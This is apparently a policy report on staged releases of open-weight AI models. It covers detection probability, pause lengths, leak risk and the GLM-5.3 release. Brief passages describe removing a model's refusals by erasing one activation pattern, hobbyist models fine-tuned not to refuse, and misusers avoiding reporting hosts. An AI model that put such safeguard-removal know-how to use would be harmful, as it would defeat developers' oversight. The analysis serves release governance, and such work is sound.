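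In a split deployment, the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can count requests and cut off an account. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. With a language model, the two machines also have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, communication alone would take 50 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. Much of the existing research is on hiding users' inputs from the server, which would make monitoring harder.

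Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved, secure chips. This could limit who runs the model, but it wouldn't by itself show the developer what users do with it. Users would need specialised equipment, and the rules would have to keep up with a wide range of machines and software. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could help only in niche applications.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of encrypting inputs for it, so users would have to send every prompt to the developer. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Large 4 has. Tse and colleagues also describe encrypting the weights and releasing the keys only to authorised chips, but nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of frontier models.

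Even if these methods worked, careful misusers would have the same reason to wait as they do during a hosted stage. For now, ordinary hosted access gives a developer more information with much less engineering.

### Estimating detection probability

Nobody seems to have measured the detection probability for any of these channels. The ranges below are judgements for a three-month stage, based on what each channel records and how easily someone misusing the model can avoid it.

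| Channel | Can it tie an act to the model? | Detection probability (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | No, they record only file requests | 0 |
| Public copies and application code | They can show a purpose, but rarely an act | under 0.5% |
| Ancestry inference | Only after someone finds a copy | 0 by itself |
| Watermarks in outputs | Yes, if the mark survives and the text is long enough | 0–0.5% |
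| Scans of open servers | They identify the model but not what people ask it | under 0.1% |
| Usage totals from hosts | They identify the model but not what people ask it | 0 |
| Hosts that screen requests and report misuse | Yes | 5–30% of misuse on those hosts |
| Incident databases | Sometimes, but mostly by repeating other reports | under 0.5% |
| Police, hotlines and security companies | Sometimes, often after a long delay | 0.2–2% |

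To combine these, let m be the share of misuse that takes place on hosts that screen and report, d the chance that those hosts detect it, and r the chance that any other channel detects the rest:

detection probability = m × d + (1 − m) × r

The table suggests 5% to 30% for d and, allowing for overlap between the other channels, 0.2% to 3% for r. If 0% to 10% of a laptop-sized model's misuse happens on hosts that screen and report, the overall detection probability is between 0.2% and about 6%. For a model that needs server hardware, a share of 5% to 60% gives a probability of about 0.4% to 19%. The upper end is unlikely once misusers learn which hosts report them. How these low rates should affect the length of a pause also depends on how many people try to misuse the model.

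A developer could replace some of these guesses with measurements. With Hugging Face's permission, it could upload harmless modified copies of its model under misleading names and see how many its searches find. It could also pay testers to send mock harmful requests through different hosts, then count how many lead to a report. These tests would show whether the channels work when people use them, but not how often real misusers avoid such hosts.

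## How long to wait, and what finding no misuse proves

A developer that publishes one model, hears of no misuse during the pause and then publishes the next is treating silence as evidence of safety. If the detection probability is low, though, the developer will probably hear nothing even if people are misusing the model. Four quantities determine how much silence should count for:

- T, the length of the pause in months
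- L, the number of months before misuse begins
- r, the number of cases a month after that
- d, the detection probability for each case

### The chance of seeing nothing

If the model is dangerous, misuse goes on for T − L months of the pause and produces r(T − L) cases on average. The developer learns of a share d of them, so it should expect r × d × (T − L) reports. If cases happen independently and at random times, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of no reports at all:

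chance of silence = exp(−r d (T − L)), when T is greater than L

There will be no reports in the first L months, because there is no misuse to find yet. A developer that wants a 95% chance of at least one report after that needs rd(T − L) to be about 3, so the pause has to last about L + 3/(rd) months.

If people start misusing a model after two months, at a rate of two cases a month, a developer that detects 5% of cases needs a pause of 32 months. Detecting half of them would shorten the pause to five months. The table gives the pause needed, in months, for other illustrative values, still with L = 2.

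| Detection probability | 2 cases a month | 20 cases a month | 200 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 752 | 77 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 152 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 32 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

A pause of a few months can reveal common misuse such as spam or fraud, even if the developer detects only a small share of it, but not rare misuse by careful people, which includes most of the worst harms.

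The last pause in GPT-2's release lasted 11 weeks, or about 2.5 months. With L = 2, r = 2 and d = 5%, reports could arrive only in about the last 16 days of that pause, and there would be about a 95% chance of receiving none even if misuse were under way. A developer that initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should therefore lower that estimate only to about 9.5% after receiving no reports. This is still above the 9.1% break-even point in the earlier release example, so the developer would still withhold the next model.

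By the same formula, if there had been about 113 or more cases of misuse a month, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of hearing of at least one. So if the developer found no misuse in 11 weeks, there were probably fewer than about 113 cases a month.

These figures assume that every case has the same chance of detection. Suppose instead that the developer doesn't know whether its monitoring works for the kind of misuse that matters, and considers a detection probability of 50% and one of zero equally likely. After five months, the chance of finding no misuse is about 52% instead of 5%, and no amount of waiting brings it below 50%. At some point the developer learns more by testing its monitoring than by extending the pause.

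### When misuse starts and when anyone finds out

The 11-week result depends heavily on L, the delay before misuse begins, and developers have little data on it. Finding no misuse lowers the 10% belief to 7.9% if misuse would begin on the first day, but doesn't lower it at all if misuse would begin after three months.

Misuse of Stable Diffusion began almost at once. The weights leaked and then came out officially in August 2022, and press reports that month described people using the model to make fake nude pictures of celebrities. Figures on more serious abuse took longer to appear. In October 2023, 14 months after the release, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month, many depicting child sexual abuse.

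The history of Meta's language model LLaMA shows when tools that could aid misuse became available, but not when misuse began. Meta offered the model to approved researchers in late February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. In mid-March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. By May, hobbyists were sharing versions trained not to refuse requests. Anyone who needed such a version for a harmful project had to make one or wait about two months after the leak.

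The shortest interval between release and a developer's response was for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a model that generates up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and said in a notice dated 5 September that it had removed the code after discovering people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. Misuse and discovery together took 11 days at most. Microsoft did not say what the misuse was, when it began or how the company found it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 11 days was L. Other users had already posted a copy of the code.

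These cases suggest that L can be a few days when a model directly produces something harmful, such as a picture or a voice, but it may be longer when people first have to build something around the model. OpenAI expected this with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that getting convincing messages from the model without much human oversight was still difficult, but that an easy public interface could change this, as an app had done for deepfakes. They called this a substantial threat but could not predict when it would happen.

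A developer can get an earlier warning by looking for preparation as well as misuse. For GPT-2, OpenAI's monitors looked for discussion of misuse, explicit plans, shared code and finished tools. They found discussion, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage. Talk is more common than misuse and starts sooner, so it gives a larger r and a smaller L, but most of it does not lead to misuse.

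The formula also needs a term for the time discovery takes. Let D be the usual delay, in months, between an act of misuse and the developer hearing of it, and let d now be the chance that the developer ever hears of it. The pause then has to last L + D + 3/(rd) months. With a three-month delay, the five-month pause in the example becomes eight months, and an 11-week pause would end before the developer heard of any misuse, however much there was.

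Medicine has better records of this delay. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, dated the first published report of harm for drugs that regulators or manufacturers later withdrew. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to that report and three years from the report to the first withdrawal. They also found that faster reports did not lead to faster action. Patients may have had the reactions long before anybody published one, so the four years include both L and D.

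The sample leaves out harmful drugs that have not been withdrawn, and the first reports of harm from those drugs may have taken longer to appear. AI misuse can also spread much faster than drug use, so the delays in the sample are a poor forecast for a model. But they show that a problem can go unnoticed for years even in a regulated industry where doctors monitor users. A developer that allows three months for the whole staged release should have a specific reason to expect reports of misuse sooner.

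Records of individual cases often omit when the harm began. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite a Spanish centre where 17.5% of reports on serious reactions left out the time between taking the drug and falling ill. In a Japanese study of more than 8,000 reports, the figure was 14.9%. Forms for reporting AI incidents should include both the date the misuse began and the date somebody found it.

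### How vets show that a disease is absent

Governments face a similar problem when they want to claim that their country is free of an animal disease. They can't test every animal, and a survey that finds nothing may have been too small to detect the disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard solution. The surveyors choose a low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate the chance that their survey would find the disease if it were that common, which is called the sensitivity of the surveillance. The higher the sensitivity, the stronger the evidence from a survey that finds nothing that the true prevalence is below the design prevalence.

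For a model release, the design prevalence corresponds to the lowest rate of misuse the developer wants to be able to rule out. The developer should choose this rate before the pause begins and publish it with the result. The sensitivity is one minus the chance of finding no misuse at that rate, so the 11-week pause had a sensitivity of about 5% at two cases a month.

In a study of a fox tapeworm that can be fatal to people, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, turned sensitivity into a probability of freedom:

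probability of freedom = (1 − p)/(1 − p × S)

Here p is the chance of infection before the survey and S is the survey's sensitivity. With p at 10% and S at 5%, the result is 90.5%, as before.

Nobody had ever found the tapeworm in Sweden. Wahlström and colleagues started from a 50% chance that it was present, then updated that estimate using ten years of negative tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boars and rodents. If the tapeworm would infect at least 1% of foxes wherever it was established, the chance that Sweden was free of it at the end of 2009 was 99%. If it might infect only 0.05% of foxes, the tests raised that chance only from 50% to 54%.

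The paper came out in February 2011. Sweden had its first confirmed case that same month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014). Tests on 2,985 foxes then found the tapeworm in three regions, at a prevalence of about 0.1%. It may have arrived after 2009, or it may have been there all along at a level the survey was unlikely to detect. Wahlström and colleagues had mentioned the second possibility. The 99% figure was sound evidence about whether 1% of foxes were infected, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that none were.

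The size of a search was also a poor guide to how likely it was to find the tapeworm. In 2009 Swedish hunters and meat inspectors examined 47,310 wild boars, with about a 3% chance of finding the tapeworm if it was there. Laboratory tests on just 305 foxes had about a 90% chance, by the paper's formula. Foxes are much more likely to carry the parasite, and few people inspecting boar meat would have recognised the damage it causes. With trained inspectors and better laboratory tests, the chance for the boars would have been above 80%. Likewise, a developer that reports reading a million forum posts hasn't shown how likely its search was to find misuse if there was any.

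Where surveyors look can matter as much as how many samples they take. In later work, *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* describes collecting fox droppings around places where researchers were trapping rodents, which carry the tapeworm's larvae. The team expected very few positive samples but found several in all four regions it searched, including two where nobody had known whether the tapeworm was present. A developer looking for misuse could similarly concentrate on forums that already trade in fraud kits, or on hosting companies that advertise that they keep no logs.

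A developer could also use Wahlström and colleagues' method to combine several searches. If monitoring of forums, hosting companies and police reports has sensitivities of 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance that all three miss the misuse is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%, so their combined sensitivity is 32%. This holds only if the searches miss misuse independently of one another.

The other feature is that old evidence loses value over time. Each year, the researchers raised their estimate of the chance of infection to allow for the parasite arriving from abroad. The equivalent for a model is a new tool or training method that makes it more dangerous. Suppose finding no misuse during the 11-week pause lowers the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 9.5%, but there is a 2% chance that somebody published such a tool in the meantime. The estimate then rises to about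 11.3%, so the developer should be slightly more worried after the pause than before it.

### Why people report so little

Most monitoring of published weights relies on other people noticing misuse and reporting it. Vets call the equivalent for animal disease "passive surveillance" and break it down into steps. Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk (2008), in *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation*, modelled how a bacterial infection that makes sheep and goats miscarry would be detected. A farmer has to call the vet, the vet has to take a sample, and the test has to work. For Switzerland, which was free of the disease, they put the chances of these steps at 20%, 50% and 95%, for an overall chance of detection of about 10%. Using the awareness levels of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common, they got about 31%.

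The inputs were expert estimates, but the model used the same disease and test for both countries, so the difference between them came from people's expectations. Monitoring may therefore work worst just after a developer announces that its AI model passed every safety test, because fewer people will be looking for problems.

Hadorn and colleagues also assumed that a farmer would ignore a single miscarriage. Under that assumption, an infection in a flock of fewer than 20 animals was unlikely to cause enough miscarriages to prompt an investigation, and the modelled chance of detection was zero. About four in five Swiss flocks were that small. Misuse that does a little harm to each of many victims could also go unnoticed, because no victim may be harmed enough to prompt an investigation.

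Records of drug reactions suggest that a detection probability of 5% isn't too pessimistic. Aung and colleagues cite a review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. Even for a life-threatening skin reaction, Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. Physicians said they hadn't reported reactions because these were already well known or too trivial, or because they weren't sure the drug was the cause. Someone investigating a phishing attack could give any of these reasons for not reporting the model behind it.

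Asking directly works much better. *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites a trial in which patients told their doctors about 1.5% to 5.1% of drug-related problems unprompted. A questionnaire listing specific known reactions raised the figure to between 29% and 49%. In the example, an improvement from 5% to 50% shortens the pause from 32 months to five.

A developer that asks hosting companies for regular reports could use the same method by sending them a short questionnaire that names the model and lists the kinds of misuse the developer expects. It could also send the questionnaire to fraud investigators and hotlines. The questionnaire should ask for suspected cases as well as proven ones, and for replies of "none", because a missing reply doesn't show that the recipient found no misuse. The gain would probably be smaller than in medicine, because patients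 usually have no reason to hide a side effect, while the people who know most about misuse are the ones committing it.

Checking whole accounts rather than single messages can also raise the detection probability. The Middlebury team found that after it fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, an existing detector recognised only a small percentage of the output as machine-written but almost never mislabelled human writing. A detector that catches 2% of machine-written posts has an 87% chance of flagging at least one post from an account with 100 of them. The false-alarm rate has to be very low for this to work, because mislabelling one human post in 1,000 would flag about 10% of innocent accounts with 100 posts.

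### Comparing a quiet pause with a commissioned test

A developer can use likelihood ratios to compare the evidence from a pause in which no misuse is found with the evidence from a commissioned test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and one with a ratio close to zero is strong evidence of safety. To update the probability that the model is dangerous, the developer converts it to odds (10% is 1 to 9) and multiplies the odds by the ratio.

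The table starts from that 10% and shows what happens when each method finds nothing. It uses the same illustrative misuse as before (L = 2, r = 2). For monitoring, it assumes the developer investigates every suspected case, so a safe model never causes a false alarm. The commissioned test, taken from the earlier release example, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

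| Evidence | Chance of finding nothing if the model is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks of monitoring, d = 5% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 5 months of monitoring, d = 5% | 74% | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| 5 months of monitoring, d = 50% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Commissioned test | 20% | 0.22 | 2.4% |

If the developer had a 5% chance of detecting a case of misuse, it would need to find none for about 17 months to be as reassured as it would be by a pass on the test. With a 50% chance, it would need about three and a half months.

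Among positive results, a confirmed case of serious misuse leaves much less doubt than a failed test. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the belief to 47%, so there is still a substantial chance of a false alarm. Drug regulators and manufacturers often act on case reports. Onakpoya and colleagues found that these were the best evidence available for 330 of the 462 withdrawals, although the share fell to 35% for drugs launched since 2000. One well-documented case can therefore justify stopping a release.

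### Whether people could and whether they will

The table combines two meanings of "dangerous". A commissioned study tests whether people could do harm with the model, while monitoring checks whether they are doing it. Actual harm also requires someone to want to cause it and to get around to doing so.

Even perfect monitoring provides limited evidence about a model's capability, because nobody may attempt misuse during the pause. Suppose a model could help with a serious attack, but there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will try to use it for one during the pause. A developer that detected every attempt would still see nothing 80% of the time. If the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had this capability, seeing no attempts would lower that estimate only to about 8.2%.

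The evidence on GPT-2 conflicted in this way. The Middlebury team fine-tuned the model on extremist texts, and its output consistently matched the ideologies in those texts, judging by distinctive words and topics. OpenAI's monitoring, however, found no direct misuse on public forums. Both findings could be true, because extremists may not have known about the model or wanted it, or may have used it privately. Solaiman and colleagues also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

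When a study finds a capability and monitoring finds no use of it, the developer should first check how sensitive the monitoring is. In the example, 11 quiet weeks at a 5% detection probability would lower the belief after a failed test only from 47% to 46%. Five quiet months at 50% would lower it to about 4%, which would give the developer a real reason to think people aren't misusing the model at the feared rate.

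Even then, the low figure describes only the people who had the model during those months. Someone with a new motive could misuse the weights years later, so for the worst harms the decision should rest on the capability finding. Monitoring that detects little misuse can reasonably outweigh that finding for harms like spam, where many people already have a motive and a few cases would do limited damage.

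If a model passes a study and misuse is later confirmed, the study missed something. The people who misused the model may have had better tools than the testers or combined several models, or the harm may have been of a kind nobody tested. The developer can investigate by giving the testers the method from the real case and asking them to repeat it. If they can, the earlier pass no longer supports releasing a stronger model. If they can't, the developer should check whether it has blamed the right model.

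### Checking forecasts against later misuse

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a developer forecast misuse from a pre-release study and later compared the forecast with what people did. Microsoft comes close on its VibeVoice project page, where it warns that people could use synthetic speech for impersonation, fraud or disinformation. But Microsoft did not predict how often or when this would happen, or say whether the misuse it found was of that kind.

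A forecast must be specific to be checked. If a developer predicts 20 cases of a certain type of fraud each month, starting two months after release, and expects to detect 5% of them, it should detect about ten in the first year. If it detects none, either the forecast or the estimated detection probability was badly wrong, and planted test cases could help show which. Detecting ten would be consistent with both estimates, but also with 40 cases a month and a detection probability of 2.5%.

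The same year would barely test a forecast of one attack every five years, because even a developer that detected half of all such attacks would expect fewer than 0.1 reports. Developers can therefore check their methods on common harms such as fraud, but they have to decide about rare, severe harms without knowing whether methods that worked for fraud also work for those.

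## Releasing to selected groups first

A developer that can't see what people do with published weights can still choose who gets the model first. In a release staged by audience, the first group might be safety researchers or security teams. They use the same model that the developer plans to publish, but the developer chose them because it trusts them, so the group includes few of the people it worries about.

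### What each group can show

Experts can find dangerous capabilities and flaws that the developer's own tests missed. Their findings are valid no matter how the developer chose them, because other people with the same skills could do the same things with the model. Defenders may also report flaws, but early access mainly gives them time to fix their own systems. Releasing to either group doesn't show how often malicious users will misuse the model.

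Suppose, for illustration, that one in 2,000 members of the public would misuse a model, and that vetting keeps out 95% of these people. The expected number of misusers among 200 vetted testers is then 0.005, so there is a 99.5% chance that the group contains none. The developer would learn almost nothing about misuse from this stage, even with perfect monitoring. If a million members of the public later used the weights, about 500 of them would misuse the model.

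A group of experts can also miss harms that depend on ease of use. Tse and colleagues divide the users who matter for open-weight risk into four types, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A security firm will test what a skilled team can do, but it is less likely to check whether a beginner could get the same result in an afternoon unless the developer asks it to.

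### Weights for approved applicants

Several developers have given the weights themselves to a selected group. In May 2022 Meta published the smaller models in its OPT family and offered the largest, 175-billion-parameter model only to researchers who applied. No leak of OPT-175B seems to have become public. Few people had much reason to want a copy, since the file took up about 350 gigabytes and the model performed roughly as well as GPT-3, which was already two years old.

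Meta used the same approach for LLaMA in February 2023, deciding on applications case by case, but the weights leaked about a week later. LLaMA came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. After compression, the smaller versions could run on a home computer, so a leaked copy was usable by far more people than a leaked copy of OPT-175B would have been. Meta kept accepting applications after the leak but could no longer control who had the model.

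In August 2022, Stability AI let the public use Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and let researchers apply for the weights. The weights leaked 12 days into the release. The leak changed the publication date only slightly, since Stability AI officially published the weights that same month, but it removed the company's option to stop the release. Keeping that option is the main reason to have a stage before publication.

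In May 2024, Google DeepMind gave a wide audience access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, through a web server with a daily limit on use. Scientists protested that they couldn't properly check a published result without the code. That November, the company published the code and offered the weights only to academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. Other groups released comparable models around the same time, including some that companies could use, so the restriction soon had less effect on who could do this kind of work.

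These cases show that a leak can end a stage within days, but not how often leaks happen, because a leak that nobody posts publicly may never be discovered.

### How many people can hold a copy

If each of n holders has a chance q of leaking the weights, and they leak independently of one another, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Adding holders also raises the chance that someone finds a given flaw. The table compares the two, assuming for illustration that each holder has a 30% chance of finding it.

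| Holders | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak if q = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | almost 100% |

Adding holders beyond about 20 does almost nothing to improve the developer's chance of finding this flaw, but it keeps increasing the risk of a leak. A larger group would be justified if each holder had only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, though the developer might do better to look for testers with more relevant skills.

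A leak also reduces the value of whatever the developer is waiting to learn. In the earlier release example, with a 10% chance of danger, testing first is worth 6.1 and publishing at once is worth −1. If a leak during the test has the same effect as publishing at once, testing is worth about 5.96 with 20 holders at q = 0.1%, but only about 1.6 with 1,000 holders.

The chance q that the weights leak from any one holder is hard to estimate. It has to include theft as well as deliberate leaks, and a thief will look for the holder with the weakest security. An organisation where 50 staff can each copy the file should count as many holders. The risk also grows with the length of the stage. If q is 0.1% a month, 20 holders give about a 6% chance of a leak over three months.

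The holders also aren't fully independent, because a model that many people want is more likely to leak from every one of them. OPT-175B and LLaMA went to similar kinds of applicants under similar terms, and only LLaMA is known to have leaked. A developer shouldn't reuse its estimate of q, each holder's chance of leaking, from the last model it shared if the next one is smaller, better or more famous. But a leak doesn't show that the vetting was careless. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.1% chance of leaking in the first week, a leak that week would still be more likely than not.

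### Traceable copies, and access without copies

A developer can discourage leaks by giving each holder a slightly different version of the weights. If a copy appears online, the differences identify whose it was. Suppose this lowers q, each holder's chance of leaking, from 0.1% to 0.05%. With 1,000 holders, the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to 39%, which is still high.

Putting different marks in each holder's copy deters people who would leak on purpose, but not a thief who steals someone else's copy. Two holders could compare their copies to find the marks and remove them, and compression might remove them by accident. The developer also can't identify the leaker until the weights are already out.

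Most testers don't need a copy of the weights, because a developer can run their experiments on its own machines, including experiments that retrain the model or read its internal activity. The developer can also limit how much data leaves those machines. A model with 753 billion parameters takes up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. If each tester could export 1 gigabyte a day, one tester would need more than two years to copy the whole model, and 20 working together would need over five weeks.

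The drawbacks of this arrangement for researchers are that the developer can see what they are trying and that its software may not support an unusual experiment. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that erasing a single pattern in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals. Hosted access to the internals might have allowed the same discovery, but only if the developer had been willing to host work meant to break its safeguards.

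The best group size therefore depends on what the developer gives the group. A few teams with a specific need can hold the weights, while a much larger group of defenders uses the hosted model. Tse and colleagues list staged release, structured access for researchers and controlled downloads for approved users together as options for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards. Controlled downloads belong with the other options only if the group is small, because they can become a full release without anyone deciding on one.

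### GLM-5.3, August 2026

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.AI planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

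Staging by model size would not have revealed the reason for the delay. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. Yet its score on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks, the number solved within the shorter time limit rose from 29 to 105. Z.AI had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

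Accounts differ somewhat on who got the model first. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings before wider access and the hosted service followed. They write that the weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.AI, and the other five work at Concordia AI, as Wagner does. The framework's only citation for the release is Z.AI's own post of 14 August. Z.AI wrote that post before publishing the weights, so it is evidence of the plan but not of whether the company followed it.

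Paying customers had the model from the start. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that it was available through Z.AI's coding subscription, and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists plans from $18 a month. Partners could still have had the model first if they tested it before the announcement. They may also have had a less restricted version, since eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says that Z.AI kept sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. The two weeks therefore combined a partner test with an ordinary hosted launch.

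The partners' main published result is a list of flaws in other people's software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or laboratories as partners, and reports 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The Italian technology company noze examined Z.AI's public register four days after the launch, and its *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes 56% of the findings to one company, Clouditera Security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes the total to Z.AI's GLM models in general, so earlier models may have found some of the flaws.

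This is useful evidence of what skilled people can do with these models, but it doesn't show what the safety assessment found, and the model card has only capability scores. Z.AI announced a date in advance, but these accounts don't name a finding that would have stopped publication.

The date left little time for outside checks. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release. At that pace, an evaluator that received GLM-5.3 on launch day would have finished after the weights were public. In a later post, noze dates the weights' publication to 25 August, three days before Z.AI's deadline. That would make the stage 11 days long.

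Z.AI's licence for the published GLM-5.3 model requires any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.AI security review before selling access to the model. Everyone else can use, modify and resell it freely. The clause could affect how the largest cloud companies host GLM-5.3, but it does not restrict a malicious user with a private copy.

### How much time defenders need

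In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that these defenders could prepare before the model reached the public. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to publish a fix. Project Glasswing did not include any plan to publish the model's weights.

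Anthropic keeps the weights of its models, so it can restrict access for as long as defenders need. In August, four months after the company reported on Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 was still available only to vetted organisations. The head start Z.AI gave defenders ended permanently when it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

Finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of vulnerabilities that its models found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew that 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%, had been fixed. The true share may be higher because Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Projects may also have had little time to deal with the latest reports. Even so, two weeks is too short to fix most of these flaws.

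When noze examined Z.AI's register on 18 August, Z.AI had made 53 of the 2,436 findings public and was withholding details of the other 2,383. Unless maintainers fixed those flaws within days, many were still open when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Attackers could then search the same software with the same model, though they wouldn't necessarily find the same flaws.

Giving more defenders access may not speed up the fixes. People have to check whether each report is real before fixing it, and noze cites a search in which 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. If a project receives 50 genuine reports in a week and its maintainers can fix five a week, they need ten weeks to clear the list, and doubling the number of testers could make it longer. A developer that wants to help such projects may do more good by paying people to check reports and write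 fixes.

The head start also ends if someone else publishes a comparable model. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which suggests roughly how long Glasswing's members have. By Z.AI's own measurements, GLM-5.3 had already matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws by August, although it was still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks.

### Who chooses the group

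Developers normally choose their own testers, and commercial interests can affect the choice. Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 barred companies from using the weights, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. The terms may also have reduced the risk of misuse, but outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

Early access to a powerful model also gives a security company an advantage over rivals outside the group, because the company can protect its customers sooner. All the partners that ChinaTechNews names are Chinese, although the flaws they found were in software used worldwide. Z.AI offered some help to outsiders by inviting open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code. Such scans let a developer help many defenders without vetting each one for full access to the model.

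Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI presented its release as an alternative to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. This is a valid objection to permanently limiting access to a selected group, but a weaker one to a short delay, provided that those teams receive the fixes.

Testers who depend on the developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it. Someone who publishes a damaging result might lose access to the next model, and a company that sells security services might also lose business. Suppose that testers would otherwise catch 80% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example, but keep quiet about a quarter of the ones they catch. The developer then hears about only 60% of dangerous models. If the testers report no problem, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 4.7% instead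 of 2.4%. The developer can't tell which figure applies, because it receives the same favourable report either way.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a review board to govern the release of models to outside researchers. Such a board could publish its requirements for access, choose among qualified applicants by lottery, and reserve places for people who study the model from a beginner's perspective. It could also guarantee testers access to the next model regardless of what they report about the current one.

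A board would need enough staff to vet applicants within days if stages are as short as Z.AI's. It would also need a binding agreement with the developer, because otherwise the developer could ignore its advice whenever a competitor was about to release a model. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to accept the same board soon. A single developer could still start by letting an outside body choose some of the testers in its first group and agreeing not to remove them for what they publish.

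## Criteria for halting and proceeding, set in advance

Independent testers have little influence on a release if the developer reads their report before deciding which findings matter. Stating the criteria beforehand makes it much harder for the developer to choose this way unnoticed.

Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, like the commissioned test in the earlier release example. If the developer named one of the five in advance, a pass on that test lowers a 10% chance of danger to 2.4%. If the developer instead looks at all five results and then cites a pass, a dangerous model will have passed at least one test 67% of the time, assuming the tests' errors are independent, and a safe model almost always will have. Someone who hears only about the cited pass should lower the estimate only to about 7%.

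People can do this without meaning to mislead anyone, as with OpenAI's two readings of the GPT-2 credibility surveys.

### How clinical trials handle repeated checks

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. If researchers check the data five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as one check meets that standard, the chance rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% chance across five separate trials because each check reuses the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

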